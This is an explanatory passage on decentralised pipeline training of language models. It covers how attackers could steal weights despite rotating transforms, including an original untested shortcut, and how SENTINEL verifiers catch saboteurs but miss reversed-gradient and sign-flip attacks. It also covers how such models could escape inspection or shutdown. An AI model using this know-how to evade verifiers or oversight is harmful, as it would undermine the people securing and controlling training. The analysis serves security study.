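The method does not work with AdamW because it keeps a running average of squared gradients. If a transform combines the entries a and b into (a + b)/√2, the new square depends on the product a·b, which the averages of a² and b² do not determine. Long and colleagues instead used Muon, which averages only the gradients.

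### How long an attacker would need

The attacker's chances depend on its share of the machines (p), the number of copies of each stage (R), the number of stages (S) and the number of transform intervals (T). Without transforms, the probability of having seen every stage is

[1 − (1 − p)^(R·T)]^S

For a transformer with transforms, it is

1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − p)^(3·R)]^S)^(T − 2)

Long and colleagues simplify these to (p·R·T)^S and (T − 2)·(3·p·R)^S. With 1% of the machines hostile, ten copies of each stage and eight stages, the simplified formulas put the attacker's chance of success at 100% after about 10 intervals without transforms and about 15,000 with them. But the simplification is accurate only for small probabilities. They also suggest keeping 3·p·R below about 0.2, and here it is 0.3. Under the full formulas, the attacker has a 50% chance after about 25 intervals without transforms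 and 33,000 with them, or about 12 minutes and 11 days if an interval lasts 30 seconds.

The next table shows how many intervals are needed for even odds for other shares of hostile machines. These figures are original calculations from the full formulas, not published or measured results.

| Hostile machines | No transforms | Transforms, no skip connections | Transforms and skip connections |
|---|---|---|---|
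| 0.5% | 50 | 122 | 4.8 million |
| 1% | 25 | 36 | 33,000 |
| 2% | 13 | 13 | 380 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The protection weakens quickly as the attacker's share grows. At a 2% share it lasts about three hours, and at 5% it makes almost no difference. Doubling the number of copies of each stage weakens it about as much as doubling the attacker's share, so the model becomes easier to steal as the run grows unless that share falls.

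In other ways the formulas are too pessimistic. They assume the system reassigns machines at random in every interval, from a pool much larger than the 80 places in this example. In practice, machines would stay in one stage and have to queue again after leaving. If the pool had only 100 machines, 1% would be a single machine, which couldn't visit eight stages within three intervals.

However, the last column of the table may overstate the protection. An attacker who holds the same stage at two times can compare the two sets of weights and work out the transforms applied in between. In the example, stage 2's second row changed from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) while its first row stayed the same, so the two transforms together must flip the sign of the second number.

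If an attacker holds stages 1 and 2 on Monday and stages 2 and 3 on Friday, they can use the two copies of stage 2 to work out how to convert between the days and make all three stages fit. The attacker would then only need to hold each pair of neighbouring stages at about the same time, as in a network without skip connections. With 1% of the machines hostile, that takes 36 intervals instead of 33,000. The conversion would be approximate during training, because the weights also change for other reasons. This shortcut is an original deduction from the published equations and has not been tested. Long and colleagues recommend keeping each machine in the same stage, which would make neighbouring stages harder to get, but an attacker with several machines could still hold two at once.

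They also assume that most participants are honest, which may not be enough to prevent copying. The pieces of the model from any one moment fit together, so a thief needs only one participant in each stage who is willing to sell. If a quarter of the 80 participants would sell, the chance that every stage has at least one seller is about 63%.

### Repairing mismatched pieces by training

An attacker with mismatched pieces can also try to repair them by training the model further. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B by giving every layer weights from a different point in training. The resulting model had a perplexity above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained one. Reducing its perplexity to 20 took at least about 60% of the compute needed to reach that level from scratch. In a longer test, reaching 17 took about 80% of the compute needed from scratch.

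A real attacker might need much less compute. The test treated every layer as a separate stage, but a stage usually contains several layers that still fit each other, so there are fewer mismatches to repair. The attacker could also freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing transform at each boundary. With eight stages, these transforms have about 29 million entries in total, compared with more than a billion weights in the model. The published tests fine-tuned the combined model and did not try training only the transforms.

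There is some room for error, since Long and colleagues expect that most attackers couldn't afford even 10% of the compute used to train the original model. That depends on the model's size, because many companies could afford 10% for a model with a billion weights.

### Checking the traffic between stages

Splitting the model also lets a saboteur send false activations to the next stage, which spoils the calculations in every later stage. Robust averaging rules don't catch this because they compare gradients from copies of the same weights.

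*SENTINEL* describes a defence that uses verifiers, which are trusted machines that relay all traffic between stages. For each stage, a verifier keeps a running average m of the activations:

m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·(average of the workers' new activations)

It then measures how far each worker's activations are from this average, using measures such as the average difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. The limits on these measures adjust automatically to the past 100 steps. A worker that exceeds a limit gets a warning, and five warnings lead to a ban. A deviation of more than 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban. The verifiers check the gradients that flow back through the pipeline in the same way.

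The tests used up to 176 workers and models with up to 4 billion weights, except for one test that used 256 workers and a smaller model. Each test began with only honest workers so the verifiers could establish normal values. In the table, "mixed" means different attackers used different methods.

| Attack and model | Flagged workers who were attackers | Attackers caught | Final loss | Loss without attack |
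|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 0.6 billion weights | 84% | 92% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Mixed, activations only, DeepSeek-V3 design with 1 billion | 95% | 97% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Mixed, activations only, 4 billion | 95% | 69% | 3.714 | 3.668 |
| Reversed gradients, 0.6 billion | None flagged | 0% | 3.893 | 3.821 |
| 1% of gradient signs flipped, 0.6 billion | None flagged | 0% | 3.990 | 3.821 |

The verifiers stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model but missed some subtler ones. Reversed gradients probably escaped detection because gradient entries average close to zero, so a gradient and its opposite are about equally far from the average. Another undetected attack, which flipped 1% of the gradient signs, raised the model's perplexity from about 46 to 54, a substantial loss of quality. *SENTINEL* argues that undetected attacks do little harm, but this is true only in comparison with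 a failed run.

The verifiers also did worse in larger runs. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, they missed attackers who added random noise to the activations, though the noise did little damage. In the same model, they caught all the attackers who sent activations from 100 steps earlier, but five out of eight flagged workers were honest. Most tests had only a quarter of the attackers active at once, and false accusations rose sharply when more than 60% acted together.

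### Would changing transforms blind the verifiers?

Transforms would disturb the verifiers' averages. In the example with two numbers, an average of (3, 1) would be out of date as soon as the first transform turned the activations into (−1, 3), and every honest worker would look suspicious. In *SENTINEL*, if more than half of a stage's workers deviate at once, the verifier treats it as a natural change and clears the flags, which would also clear any saboteur who attacked at the same moment.

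The old average would still have about 10% of its influence after 22 steps, so with a transform every 100 steps, the checks could be unreliable for a fifth of the run or more. In the published pseudocode, the verifier also issues warnings and bans before it checks whether half the stage deviated, so it might ban honest workers.

The stages could solve this by sending each transform to the verifiers, which could then convert their averages exactly. But the transforms would also let the verifiers connect pieces from different times. Neither Long and colleagues nor *SENTINEL* reports testing the two methods together.

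Even without the transforms, a dishonest verifier could train a substitute for each stage, because it sees what goes into and comes out of every one. If it also chooses the training text, it could send the same text through the model before and after a transform and calculate the transform from the difference. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical for ordinary participants, since the same text rarely passes through the model twice, but a machine that controls the input could repeat text deliberately.

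*SENTINEL* therefore recommends that the project's organiser run the verifiers. They don't need GPUs, and each costs an estimated 15 cents or so an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. This is affordable, but it requires the strangers to trust the organiser.

### A public run with 330 machines

Pluralis Research, which developed both methods, held an open training run from 14 May to 23 June 2026 using a system called Agora. Avraham and colleagues report that 612 clients, counted by internet address, tried to join and 208 got in. About 60 machines could contribute at a time, and the median wait was 5.8 hours. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, so someone who kept leaving and rejoining would not have stood out.

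Contributors needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second. At that speed, the uncompressed activations for one passage of 4,096 tokens would take more than three seconds to send. Agora compressed them 100-fold, which cut the time to about 0.03 seconds. Copies of the same stage had to stay similar, so they averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps while training continued. Connections faster than the minimum did not increase throughput. Delay affected it more, although the machines with the longest delays also tended to have slower GPUs.

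The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of GPU computing capacity, this was 63% of the throughput of a conventional cluster training a similar model. The loss stayed slightly above that of a centralised comparison run, which covered the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps.

Agora protected the model mainly by restricting contributors to the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Someone who collected all five middle stages would still have had to train replacements for the other 12 layers and for the parts that convert tokens to vectors and back.

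Agora also checked each machine's hardware, connection and software before admitting it, then issued a signed credential that other machines could verify. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the weights, but contributors supplied some of those weights, and Avraham and colleagues describe no robust rule for combining them. A dishonest contributor who got past the software check could have sent false weights.

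The account of the run does not mention changing transforms or *SENTINEL*'s checks. The transforms would not have worked in their published form because the run used AdamW. They would also have interfered with how machines joined. New contributors started from a checkpoint that could be hundreds of steps old, then caught up by receiving averaged weights over 400 steps. With a transform every 100 steps, the old weights would no longer match the new ones, and averaging the two would produce meaningless weights.

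Pluralis had machines in every stage and stored the checkpoints, so it could have assembled the full model at any time, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. Pluralis's first and last stages alone provided 30% of the computing capacity. If its machines in the middle stages were equally powerful, its total share was about 56%.

### An open run that gave the model away

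Covenant-72B, the run over ordinary internet connections described earlier, avoided the problem of theft by publishing its weights.

| | Covenant-72B | Agora run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| What a contributor held | The whole model | One middle stage |
| Contributors | At least 70 participants over the run | 330 machines, about 60 at a time |
| Minimum equipment | Enough for a full copy | One GPU with 24 GB of memory |
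| Main check on contributions | A validator scored each update | Checks before joining |
| Who could get the whole model | Anyone | Pluralis |

Publishing the weights made it possible to check contributions more thoroughly. Each Covenant-72B participant sent an update to the whole model, so the validator could measure whether that update helped. A machine in a pipeline does only part of the calculation, so its effect is harder to separate from the other stages' effects. But the pipeline let people contribute with a single consumer GPU.

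### Inspecting or shutting down a model that nobody holds

Long and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their method. If nobody can obtain the weights, safety researchers cannot examine them and authorities cannot disable them. Someone could use the method to run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown. They suggest that participants with different interests jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use. They also suggest logging public measurements so that outsiders can check its safety.

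This would help detect harmful answers, but it would not let researchers look for dangerous tendencies inside the model. It also relies on enforcement by participants who may earn money from the model's use.

The model could still be inspected if one participant from each stage cooperated by saving its weights at an agreed moment, because the pieces would fit together. Shutting it down would take even less agreement, because the model stops working if every copy of any one stage goes offline. In the Agora run, Pluralis could have done this alone by switching off the first or last stage. The objection is therefore strongest for a future system in which no organiser controls a whole stage and the participants refuse to cooperate.
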